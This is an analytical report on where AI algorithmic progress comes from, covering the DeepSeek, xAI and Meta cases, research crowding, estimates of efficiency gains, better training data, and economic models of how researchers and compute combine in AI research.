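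Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and that o1 took about ten times as much, though it calls the o1 figure speculative. Algorithmic progress explains only a little of this difference. If methods improve threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 1.4 in the four months between the two releases. The rest could come from better research at DeepSeek, copying, R1's weaker performance outside the benchmarks, or an error in the o1 estimate.

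DeepSeek did invent useful methods, such as GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same problem. Khatri and colleagues' reinforcement learning procedure resembles it. A shortage of compute may encourage invention, because a laboratory with small training runs risks less on an unproven idea. But Epoch AI doubts that laboratories short of compute innovate faster overall. They can run fewer experiments, and Transformer-based large language models, the scaling laws and the first reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI, which had plenty of compute.

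Copying is a simpler explanation, since an imitator already knows that the goal is possible. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release despite limited public information. Several laboratories besides DeepSeek built reasoning models within months of o1.

A laboratory can also train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a practice often called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. American companies want their government to regulate distillation, according to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026). DeepSeek trained smaller models on the outputs of its own R1 model. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the mathematics test AIME, compared with 79.8% for R1, while one with 1.5 billion scored only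 28.9%.

About 4 billion tokens can be enough for distillation, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from its exchanges with Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute a laboratory needs several-fold, but not tenfold. It works best for narrow skills. A model probably still needs a lot of its own reinforcement learning to reason across many kinds of tasks.

The size of China's lag doesn't show which explanation is right, because a lack of compute alone could cause it. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps between 4 and 14 months. A tenfold increase in training compute is worth roughly nine months of progress at the frontier, so a laboratory with equally good methods and a tenth of the compute would trail by about nine months. Because the value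 of compute is uncertain, this estimate could be anywhere from 2 to 16 months.

Copying with a delay of several months would produce much the same gap. A laboratory with better researchers might occasionally overtake the leader, which a laboratory that only copies should never do. No Chinese model has led the ECI since 2023, but a tenfold disadvantage in compute could explain this even if China had the better researchers.

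### xAI

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, had the opposite combination of a short history and a great deal of computing power. Elon Musk founded it in 2023. Two years later it released Grok 4, whose training took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of. That is more than 100 times the estimate for DeepSeek's R1. A new company could therefore buy its way to frontier-scale training within two years, provided it had enough money and could attract a capable team.

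The extra compute did not give xAI a lasting lead. A month after Grok 4's release, OpenAI's GPT-5 set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with a comparatively small training run. Epoch AI thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 are probably inefficient for their size.

An inexperienced organisation might waste compute because it lacks tested methods, good data or engineers with experience of such runs. But xAI also divided its compute unusually. According to its own chart, Grok 4 received about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. If Ord is right that reinforcement learning gives poor returns, this split would have made each FLOP less productive.

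xAI's total supply of compute was also smaller than its training run suggests. At the end of 2025 it used about a third as much compute as OpenAI. A company that puts a large part of a smaller supply into one run has less left for experiments, so it finds fewer ways to make the next run efficient. The weak return on Grok 4's compute could therefore partly reflect a shortage of experimental compute rather than a shortage of good researchers.

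### Meta

Meta had an established AI organisation and plenty of compute when it released Llama 4 in April 2025, but the models disappointed many developers. Meta reportedly discussed abandoning Behemoth, the largest version. It then invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI, hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and put him in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. As part of the same effort, Meta made large offers to researchers at other laboratories. The new team released Muse Spark in April 2026, about ten months after Wang's arrival.

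A shortage of compute can't easily explain the weakness of Llama 4, though Meta also uses its chips to recommend posts and advertisements, among other things. Epoch AI guesses in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that Meta's AI laboratory gets roughly half of the company's compute. Even so, the laboratory used nearly as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025. Anthropic had far better models, so people, methods, data or management must have made a large difference.

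Muse Spark is weaker evidence of what the new team achieved, because nobody can observe what Meta would have released without the new recruits. Methods for training reasoning models spread through the industry between the two releases, so the old team might also have produced a much better model by 2026. Meta kept buying chips, and its new recruits brought knowledge from other laboratories. The reorganisation may also have helped by giving the model project more freedom within the company.

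The new team has not put Meta ahead of its rivals. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra appear to have been the two highest-scoring models on the ECI in November 2026, judging by Epoch AI's report on their performance at real work.

### What the three companies have in common

All three cases count against the idea that one input alone determines results. DeepSeek came close to the frontier with little compute, while xAI and Meta had a lot and still fell behind companies that used it better. But these cases can't be used to estimate how much progress an extra hundred researchers would bring. That would require comparing similar teams with different amounts of compute, or teams of different sizes with the same amount. These companies differ in both team size and compute, as well as in their data, their aims and how much they could learn from others.

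The choice of examples also distorts the comparison. People discuss DeepSeek because it did surprisingly well, and Llama 4 because it did surprisingly badly. Many other laboratories had little compute and never built a notable model. Including them would make a shortage of compute look more damaging than DeepSeek's case suggests.

### Crowding onto the same ideas

Adding researchers also helps less if they all work on the same ideas. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, looked for such crowding in 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. They took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly each year's papers were spread across the keywords. The coefficient is 0 if every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 if a few keywords account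 for almost all uses.

The coefficient stayed flat for decades, then rose from 0.26 in 2017, the year the Transformer appeared, to 0.33 in 2025. AI's share of computer-science papers rose from 40% to over 55% over the same period.

Lu and colleagues also assigned 3.7 million authors to AI, systems or theory according to what they mostly published each year. Of the 918,862 moves between these fields, 54% ended in AI. People also left AI, but their departures made up at most the other 46%, so AI's net gain was at least 8% of all moves, or about 70,000. Lu and colleagues report a net gain in every year.

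They describe the typical newcomer to AI as a moderately established, mid-career researcher. But according to their methods, the peak "age" of 31.8 counts the years since a researcher's first paper, which would be late in most careers.

The study's boldest claim is that each breakthrough increases the number of ideas a field can support but then exhausts them faster. It counts every noun in titles and abstracts as an idea once the noun appears in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years. An idea dies after three years below that standard, though it can come back. Lu and colleagues then fitted the number of living ideas in each period with

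L(t) = n₀ + K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where n₀ is the starting level, K is the possible growth, r is its speed and t₀ is the year when growth is fastest. After a later year t_d, they multiply the curve by e^(−r_d(t − t_d)), so that it can decline at a rate r_d. By this measure, the fall below the expected ceiling was modest after AlexNet, the image-recognition model that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, and severe after the Transformer. They found a similar pattern in structural biology after two breakthroughs there.

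The curve has six adjustable numbers, and the period from 2012 to 2017 has only about six yearly observations. A curve that flexible can fit almost any short series, so the comparison between periods is weak evidence that cycles are getting shorter. The apparent decline in the newest ideas is even weaker evidence. Lu and colleagues say that too few years have passed since large language models took off, and their December 2025 data snapshot probably missed some recent papers.

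Popular AI (2026), in *Study of 7.2 million papers*, objects that a noun isn't the same as an idea. Researchers can describe a new method in familiar words, and a fashionable term can spread without any discovery behind it. The newsletter adds that investment and compute grew at the same time as the Transformer spread, so the study can't show which of them narrowed the field. The study also misses most unpublished work in industry, which matters here because frontier laboratories keep many of their methods secret.

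Crowding could also affect which new ideas get published. Lu and colleagues found that between 2017 and 2025, reviewers' average confidence in their own judgement fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale. Part of the drop could come from a changing mix of conferences, since ICLR is the only one they list before 2021. They also simulated a rule, now common at large conferences, that authors who submit more papers must review more. Under this rule, the most productive authors gained influence over what got accepted, and the accepted topics moved closer to their tastes. The simulation assumes that reviewers strongly prefer work like their own, so it illustrates a possible effect but not its size.

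If crowding is real, it would lower λ in the formula for algorithmic progress, because doubling the number of researchers would yield fewer new discoveries when many pursue the same ones. That need not slow progress soon. Research attention has narrowed since 2017, yet AI capabilities have kept rising quickly, and a field that concentrates on a successful method may improve it faster. Lu and colleagues accept that concentration can be efficient, but they fear it could slow progress later, when the current methods stop improving and few researchers have kept working on alternatives.

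## Where algorithmic progress comes from

Algorithmic progress is hard to measure because developers rarely retrain the same model with methods from a different year. Researchers mostly infer it from models that companies have released, and their central estimates range from about 3-fold to about 60-fold a year.

### Two methods of estimation

The simpler method tracks the least training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. A researcher picks a level, finds each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fits a line to these records over time. If the record falls from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP in a year, algorithmic progress at that level is tenfold a year. The researcher repeats this at several levels and averages the rates.

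Each line usually rests on a handful of models, so one unusual pair can distort it. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4, came out about a month later and used about a fifth as much training compute. If the compute needed fell fivefold every month, it would fall about 240 million-fold (5^12) in a year. More likely, xAI trained Grok 4 inefficiently.

The other method fits a statistical model to many AI models at once. A simple version adds the release date t, in years, to the formula that links capability to compute:

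capability = k log₁₀ F + m t + constant

where F is again training compute, k is the gain from a tenfold increase in it, and m is the yearly gain from better methods. A year of better methods is then worth as much as multiplying compute by 10^(m/k). If k is 10 points and m is 5, algorithmic progress is about 3.2-fold a year. If k is only 5 points, the same yearly gain makes it tenfold. A modest error in the return to compute can therefore change the result a lot, and Ho and colleagues had little data from which to estimate that return.

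The formula also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, which is false. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods, part of the benefit of those methods is counted in k, and algorithmic progress looks slower than it is. If some laboratories use extra compute to make up for poor methods, algorithmic progress looks faster than it is. Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this problem, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than the best-known estimate.

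### Why the estimates differ

Anson Ho of Epoch AI and several coauthors published the best-known estimate in 2024. They estimated that algorithmic progress in pretraining language models was threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. In 2026 Ho reviewed the evidence again and gave 10-fold a year as his own best guess for all training, including post-training.

The highest of the main estimates was published in December 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. MIRI applied the first method to models released between 2023 and 2025. The median rate across capability levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. One critic objected that the result depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which had used so much compute for their level of capability that later models could easily match them with less. Without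 both models, however, the median was still 16 and the weighted average fell only to 44, and the critic withdrew the objection.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 study | pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | mostly pretraining | 6× | 2–50× |
| MIRI, 2025 | catching up, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200× |
| Anson Ho's judgement, 2026 | all training | 10× | 2–50× |

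The ranges aren't equivalent. The first is a 95% interval, and the second reflects differences between model families. The last two are 80% intervals based on personal judgement, and MIRI's best guess is 20-fold.

The estimates disagree partly because they cover different things. The 2024 study covers only the period before reasoning models, whose training methods improved results on some benchmarks by as much as a roughly tenfold increase in pretraining compute would. If an improvement of that size arrived over two years, it would add a factor of about 3.2 a year and raise a threefold annual rate to more than ninefold. But reasoning models also use more compute at inference, so part of the compute apparently saved in training is used there instead.

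MIRI's estimate also measures how fast developers can match an existing capability, which is easier than reaching a new one, partly because they can distill a small model from a larger one. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT and took only 3% of the compute. That looks like a saving of more than thirtyfold, but it leaves out the compute used to train BERT, without which DistilBERT couldn't have existed. Such savings are a poor guide to how much compute the next record will take. Later models may also be better tuned to well-known benchmarks, which would make progress look faster under either method.

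Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who can see data that outsiders can't, guessed in 2025 that better methods improved efficiency about fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum essay from 2026, calculates that this rate would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years, and suggests that Amodei may be counting some gains twice. If a company buys more chips, the larger cluster might at first run at 40% of its peak speed instead of 60%, until engineers bring it back to 60%. The company might record that recovery as a 1.5-fold improvement in methods, but an outsider measuring the growth in compute would already have counted it there. This explanation is a guess about what Amodei meant, and the essay acknowledges that it was written without experience of training language models.

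### Old ideas that gain from scale

A tenfold gain in efficiency each year seems hard to reconcile with how little the models' design has changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, both Transformers, came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of such gains. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Using an older way of encoding each token's position increased the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, and using an older activation function, which transforms the signals inside the network, increased it by a factor of 1.17. Changes in how developers lower the learning rate made less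 than 5% difference.

Even these small gains don't simply multiply. Based on individual tests, reversing four changes at once should have raised the compute requirement 3.4-fold, but the requirement rose only 1.3-fold. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would probably work worse than it did in the Model T. Testing components separately can therefore exaggerate their contributions.

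Adding other innovations from the literature brought the explained gain to less than 100-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain found in the 2024 study. Most of the missing gain appeared in a comparison of the Transformer with the older LSTM at several scales, which showed that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. In the fitted curves, the loss above the irreducible floor falls as C^(−a), where C is compute and a is 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a Transformer trained with C operations, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.39, which is about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. The last two rows of the table extend the second row at this rate.

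| Transformer's training compute | Times as much compute an LSTM would need | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP | 6.3 | fit to experiments |
| 3 × 10^16 FLOP | 26 | fit to experiments |
| 10^20 FLOP | about 600 | extrapolation |
| 10^23 FLOP | about 9,000 | extrapolation |

Correcting the 2020 advice on how to divide compute between parameters and data also mattered more at larger scales. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, a developer who followed the old advice wasted less than a fifth of its compute at 10^20 FLOP, but almost nine tenths at 2 × 10^23 FLOP. At the larger scale, they estimate a total gain of 21,400-fold over the LSTM. Measured logarithmically, 91% of that gain comes from the move to Transformers and the corrected scaling advice.

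If this is right, developers can record rapid algorithmic progress for years without any new ideas, just by training larger models. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of modern Transformers that grow each year but otherwise stay the same. All are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. The series becomes about 63% more efficient every year relative to an LSTM, but it is always about twice as efficient as a standard Transformer, so its yearly progress against that baseline is zero.

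Forecasters count part of the gain twice if they add a rate of algorithmic progress measured against LSTMs to the returns to compute on today's Transformers. A freeze in training compute would also immediately stop some of the measured algorithmic progress, even if research continued.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The weakest part of this argument is that it extrapolates from much smaller experiments. Epoch AI notes that the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, and below 10^17 for LSTMs, while the main results concern 10^23, at least five orders of magnitude higher. The final experiments took three days on eight older GPUs. Nobody has trained an LSTM at anything like 10^23 FLOP, so the comparison at that scale relies on a hypothetical model.

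A small error in the exponents greatly changes the estimated gain over that distance. In one sensitivity analysis, Gundlach and colleagues started from a total gain of 3,360-fold by 2023, about half of their main estimate of 6,930. They varied the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction, keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, and the total ranged from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. The move to Transformers and the corrected scaling advice accounted for most of the gain throughout, so that finding is more reliable than the total.

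The LSTM might also do better with more careful tuning. Researchers have spent years learning how to train Transformers at scale, whereas Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on how to scale LSTMs. Removing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, lowered the loss of one LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. If changing other settings improved larger LSTMs even more, the Transformer's advantage would grow more slowly than it does in the table.

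Their main estimate works out to about 2.2-fold a year, far below Ho's 10-fold. The estimate excludes post-training and most improvements in data. Scale-dependence also can't explain why models have recently improved without much growth in training compute. Ho thinks better data explains that more easily.

### Better data

Early language models learned from web pages with little filtering. Developers now remove poor text, choose the mix of sources and generate additional text with other models. They also pay experts to write examples and build tasks for reinforcement learning. Surge AI, a company that sells such data, had reached over $1 billion in revenue by 2025, and according to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. This spending is indirect evidence that the data improves their models, since companies probably wouldn't pay so much for it otherwise.

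An experiment described in *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, directly separated the effects of model recipes and training data. It combined public recipes for building and training a model with public text collections, using one recipe and one collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections from pages linked on Reddit to a heavily filtered sample of the whole web. The experiment tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

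At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and the newer model recipe cut it 3.7-fold. If these gains multiplied, the two together would have cut it 44-fold. But the joint improvement was only about 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold over the six years. As in Gundlach and colleagues' tests, combining separately measured improvements overstates the total.

The result also depends on the test. The Pile, a public collection that includes scientific papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents, did worse than the older Reddit-based collection. The benchmarks mostly use ordinary English, so much of the Pile's specialized material may not have helped. The Pile could easily do better on a test of programming.

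Larger models may gain less from filtering because they can learn from a mixture of good and mediocre text, while small models have little capacity and need carefully chosen text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which forces the developer to repeat it. By contrast, many changes to model design make large training runs possible by keeping them stable. A test with small models can't measure that benefit, so the 12-to-3.7 ratio may not hold at the frontier. The experiment also left out text generated by other models, which laboratories use widely.

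A cheap copy of GPT-2 gives another rough comparison. OpenAI trained the original in 2019 for about $43,000, and the programmer Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matches its score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests how the 600-fold saving might divide:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper computing hardware | 6× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× |
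| Software that uses the hardware better | 2.5× |
| Better data | 8× |

These factors are guesses that multiply to the known total, and only the hardware figure is based on a measured trend. Without cheaper hardware, the saving is 100-fold over seven years, or about 1.9-fold a year. That is close to the rate found in the data experiment and much slower than the estimates for frontier models. Both comparisons used small models, so scale-dependence would predict the gap, but neither includes the newer data and reasoning methods that frontier laboratories keep secret.

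Data and scale-dependence can both be important, because better data may change how fast models improve with compute. If compute stopped growing, a laboratory could keep buying better data, at least until it had used the best available sources, but the extra gains from running a known method at larger scale would end.

### Dividing past progress between compute and algorithms

Over the decade or so covered by Ho's 2024 study, training compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude and algorithmic efficiency by a little more than four. On a logarithmic scale, compute therefore accounted for about 60% of the growth in effective compute and algorithms for about 40%. Ho and colleagues later estimated that better methods accounted for slightly more than half of recent gains in capability.

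Such percentages assume that each contribution has a definite size, but when gains depend on scale, the size depends on the order in which the contributions are counted. Suppose a developer moves from an LSTM trained with 10^15 FLOP to a Transformer trained with 10^23. According to the table above, this is equivalent to increasing the LSTM's compute by almost 12 orders of magnitude. If the developer adopts the Transformer first, the new design accounts for 0.8 orders of magnitude, or 7% of the total, and the added compute accounts for the rest. If the developer adds the compute first, the Transformer accounts for nearly 4 orders of magnitude, or 33%. Neither calculation is more correct, because much of the gain requires both the Transformer and the added compute.

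Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is the best-known advocate of giving compute most of the credit. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that general methods which can use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a problem. The Transformer fits this description, since much of its advantage appears only with large amounts of compute. But if the extrapolation is roughly right, an LSTM with the same budget would have achieved far less, so research can still matter under Sutton's argument, which suggests that the most valuable ideas are those that let developers make good use of more compute.

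### An economic estimate

Researchers' own contribution is missing from any split between compute and algorithms, because people use compute to find the algorithms. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, tried to include it with a standard formula from economics:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is research output, K is computing capacity, L is the number of researchers and A is productivity. The exponents are elasticities, and Douglas and Verstyuk set α at 0.20.

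Douglas and Verstyuk obtained computing's exponent of 0.20 from wages instead of fitting it to AI progress. In a competitive market, a firm hires until one more employee adds as much value as they cost, so under this formula labour's exponent equals its share of income. In 2017, pay made up about 80% of the value added by American firms that provide scientific research and development. They therefore gave labour an exponent of 0.80 and computing the remaining 0.20. The same calculation for the whole American economy gives capital an exponent of about 0.45.

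The low exponent for computing, 0.20, could explain why the yearly numbers of AI papers and patents doubled only about every ten years while computing capacity doubled roughly every two. With that exponent, half a doubling of computing capacity (K) each year gives a tenth of a doubling of output (Y), or one doubling in ten years.

This simple version omits growth in the number of researchers and in productivity. If the number of researchers had grown by even 3% a year, the formula would predict a doubling of output about every seven and a half years. Douglas and Verstyuk used the number of Americans employed as computer scientists and systems analysts, which grew faster than total employment, though much more slowly after 2000. The ratio of 5 to 1 therefore supports the exponent only approximately.

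Given actual data on computing and staff, the model fits papers and patents well over several decades, with R² values of 0.88 and 0.93. It fits AI benchmarks less well. Douglas and Verstyuk combined results from thousands of benchmarks into an index, which doubled every two and a half to three years, about as fast as patents grew after 2012. The model predicts much slower growth unless computing for AI rose faster than computing in general.

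The model assumes that AI research always used the same share of the country's computers, but that share probably rose. Nvidia's revenue, a rough guide to spending on AI hardware, grew from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. Douglas and Verstyuk found that the model fits the benchmark index better if it assumes that computing for AI grew as fast as the compute used in individual training runs, but then it no longer fits the number of papers.

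The exponent of 0.20 is also a poor guide to today's frontier laboratories. It describes an industry that spends most of its money on people, while staff account for only about a third of the cost of developing a frontier model. The same wage calculation would give computing about 0.67 and labour 0.33 there. With computing capacity doubling every two years, output would then double about every three years instead of every ten, even with no new staff. Because the result varies this much with the choice of industry, it isn't enough to determine how much frontier progress depends on researchers.

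Douglas and Verstyuk see further support in the scaling laws, whose exponents are also small, at about 0.05 to 0.15. The similarity may be a coincidence, because those exponents describe how one model's performance changes with its training compute, while 0.20 describes how a whole field's output changes with its total computing capacity.

### Inputs that grew together

These exponents are hard to estimate directly from history because money, compute and staff have all grown quickly during the same years, and a statistical method can separate their effects only if they sometimes vary independently.

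Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples every year while a laboratory doubles its research staff and quadruples its experimental compute. Staff then grow by one doubling a year and compute by two, while efficiency grows by about 1.58 doublings. Any pair of elasticities that satisfies

1.58 = staff elasticity × 1 + compute elasticity × 2

fits the record perfectly. The table gives three such pairs and the pace to which algorithmic progress would eventually settle if the laboratory stopped hiring but kept quadrupling its experimental compute.

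| Staff elasticity | Compute elasticity | Progress while both grow | Progress after hiring stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.58 | 0 | 3× a year | none |
| 0.79 | 0.40 | 3× a year | 1.7× a year |
| 0 | 0.79 | 3× a year | 3× a year |

More years of the same growth wouldn't help, because every row would still fit the data equally well. Small departures from the trend contain some information, but errors in the estimates of staff and compute can easily be as large. If productivity also improves for some other reason, there are three unknowns instead of two.

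Progress also leads to more staff and compute, because companies raise more money, buy more chips and hire more people when a new method works. A study that finds more staff and compute alongside faster progress may therefore be measuring this effect as well as the effect of staff and compute on progress. Economists have known about this problem since the 1940s, and Douglas and Verstyuk took their exponent from wages because of it.

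Controlled experiments can avoid part of the difficulty. Gundlach and colleagues varied compute while holding the design fixed, so they could measure what a Transformer adds at each scale they tested. But such experiments test methods that someone has already found, so they can't show how many researchers or failed training runs it took to find them.

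## Whether researchers and compute can replace each other

Economists can't tell from past growth alone how much researchers and experimental compute each contributed, so they use a model with two equations. One describes how research effort turns into progress, and the other describes how researchers and compute combine into research effort. The second equation contains the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well a laboratory could make up for a shortage of chips with more researchers, or the reverse.

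### The research equation

Growth models of the early 1990s implied that an economy with more researchers would grow faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that data from industrialised countries contradict this. In his model, long-run growth depends on how fast the population grows, among other things. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write his equation as

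growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

As before, A is algorithmic efficiency and R is research effort, while θ is a constant.

The exponent λ is below 1 if there is a penalty for working in parallel. Doubling the effort then less than doubles the rate of progress, because teams duplicate each other's work and some projects can't start until others have finished. If λ is 0.5, ten times the effort makes progress only about 3.2 times as fast.

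The exponent β combines two effects of past discoveries, which can provide better tools but also use up the easy ideas. If β is above zero, the second effect is stronger.

The returns to research are λ/β, but two fields with equal returns can react differently to a hiring surge. Suppose λ and β are both 1 in one field and both 0.4 in another. If research effort doubles overnight, progress becomes twice as fast in the first field and 32% faster in the second. The boost fades sooner in the first field because discoveries there use up the easy ideas more quickly. Each field eventually gains one extra doubling of efficiency.

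Most older studies found a large penalty for parallel work. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists estimates from national economies, and most of these estimates put the exponent on research effort between 0.1 and 0.5. With an exponent of 0.2, doubling the effort yields only 15% more ideas. But several of these studies relied on patents, and Erdil and colleagues warn that changes in patent law can alter the number of patents even when research stays the same.

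### Ideas that get harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that β is above zero. It found that research effort had risen substantially across a range of industries, products and firms, while output per researcher had fallen sharply. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Growth continued because the research workforce grew enough to compensate.

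Research can still have high returns when ideas get harder to find. An 18-fold increase in researchers is about 4.2 doublings. If chip density doubled every two years for about 45 years, it doubled more than 20 times, or about five times for each doubling of researchers. Eth and Davidson cite similar figures of about 7 for computing hardware and 5 for GPUs in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), though they think both may be too high.

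Returns look much lower for the American economy as a whole. Bloom and colleagues' estimate for total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, is about 0.32. Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the data and got about 0.25, but they couldn't rule out that λ was zero, which would mean that measured research effort had no effect on productivity. Measured research effort and productivity rose almost in step from 1948 to 2014, with a correlation of 0.974, so the 66 years of data were worth only about three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately.

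### Returns to research in software

Erdil and colleagues also estimated the returns to research in five areas of software.

| Field | Central estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (savings in data) | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming (a type of optimisation) | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
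| Stockfish (a chess program) | 0.8 | about 0.6–1.1 |

Stockfish has by far the best data. Its efficiency grew 55% a year between 2013 and 2024, while research input, measured by the number of tests developers ran on new versions of the program, grew 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives returns of 2.4, but a model that uses the timing of each improvement gives 0.83. The simple division is reliable only under certain conditions, such as steady exponential growth in both series. Because research input is a count of tests, the estimates reflect the returns to running more experiments more than the returns to adding researchers.

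The other four estimates rest on much less data. For each field, Erdil and colleagues had one average rate of improvement and a count of the authors who published on the subject, so the results depend heavily on the initial assumptions.

Eth and Davidson used these figures to estimate the returns for AI software. They give most weight to computer vision, and add that better post-training and new capabilities could each double the figure. Their best guess is 1 to 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 for a scenario in which hardware stops growing, because part of past progress may have come from more compute for experiments. Whether AI that does its own research could keep accelerating depends mostly on whether the value is above 1.

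Leaving compute out of research effort could have a large effect on the estimated returns. Efficiency in computer vision doubled every nine months, or 1.33 times a year, while the number of authors doubled about 0.92 times a year. If authors are the only input, the returns are the ratio of these two rates, 1.45. If experimental compute doubled twice a year and counts for half of research effort, effort grew by 1.46 doublings a year and the returns fall to 0.9.

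Many estimates are based on algorithmic progress of threefold a year. Anson Ho of Epoch AI puts it at tenfold, which would roughly double the estimated returns. But he also thinks some of the gains attributed to researchers came from training larger models, which would lower the returns. He is unsure which correction is larger.

### Combining people and compute

None of these estimates shows what would happen if only one input grew. For that, economists often use a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution, σ. With equal weights, it is

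R = (½ K^s + ½ L^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

K is experimental compute and L is the number of researchers, both measured relative to today. Suppose the number of researchers rises tenfold while compute stays the same, so L is 10 and K is 1. If σ is 0.5, then s is −1. The average of 1 and 1/10 is 0.55, so research effort rises to 1/0.55, or about 1.8 times today's level. The table shows the result for other elasticities.

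| σ | Effort with 10× the researchers | With 1,000× | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 330× | none |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× | none |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× | 2× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |

When the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute (σ) is below 1, the two are complements, and fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort however many researchers are added. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes. When σ is exactly 1, effort is a product of powers of the two inputs. Douglas and Verstyuk used this form, with exponents of 0.20 for computing and 0.80 for labour. If the exponents are instead equal, at 0.5 each, doubling only the number of researchers gives half a doubling of effort, an increase of about 41%. Eth and Davidson's reduction from 1–4 to 0.5–2 is also a halving.

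The parallel-work penalty shrinks these differences. With λ at 0.4, ten times as many researchers would speed up progress by a factor of 1.8 if the elasticity is 2.58, 1.6 if it is 1, and 1.3 if it is 0.5.

A shortage of researchers can also limit the gains from more compute. Compute per employee has been growing at OpenAI and Anthropic, so if σ is low, researchers are becoming the scarce input and each additional chip adds less. A slowdown in hiring would then slow progress more than a slowdown in chip purchases.

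### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu made what they call a first estimate of σ for frontier AI research, using yearly data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The data contain 27 observations, 11 of them from DeepMind.

They inferred σ from what the companies bought. A company that wants to do a given amount of research as cheaply as possible will shift towards whichever input becomes relatively cheaper. If w is a researcher's pay and p is the price of compute, the model implies

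ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

If researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of compute, a company would use six times as much compute per researcher when σ is 2.58, twice as much when σ is 1, and the same amount when σ is 0. Each company has its own constant, so lasting differences between companies don't affect the result.

With raw compute as the input, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which makes researchers and compute strong substitutes. But researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest models, and these take more compute as the models grow. They therefore ran a second version that replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, defined as research compute divided by training compute, times a constant for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. The estimate fell to −0.10. Elasticities can't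 be negative in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

They repeated both estimates with different samples and methods.

| Sample or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
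| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
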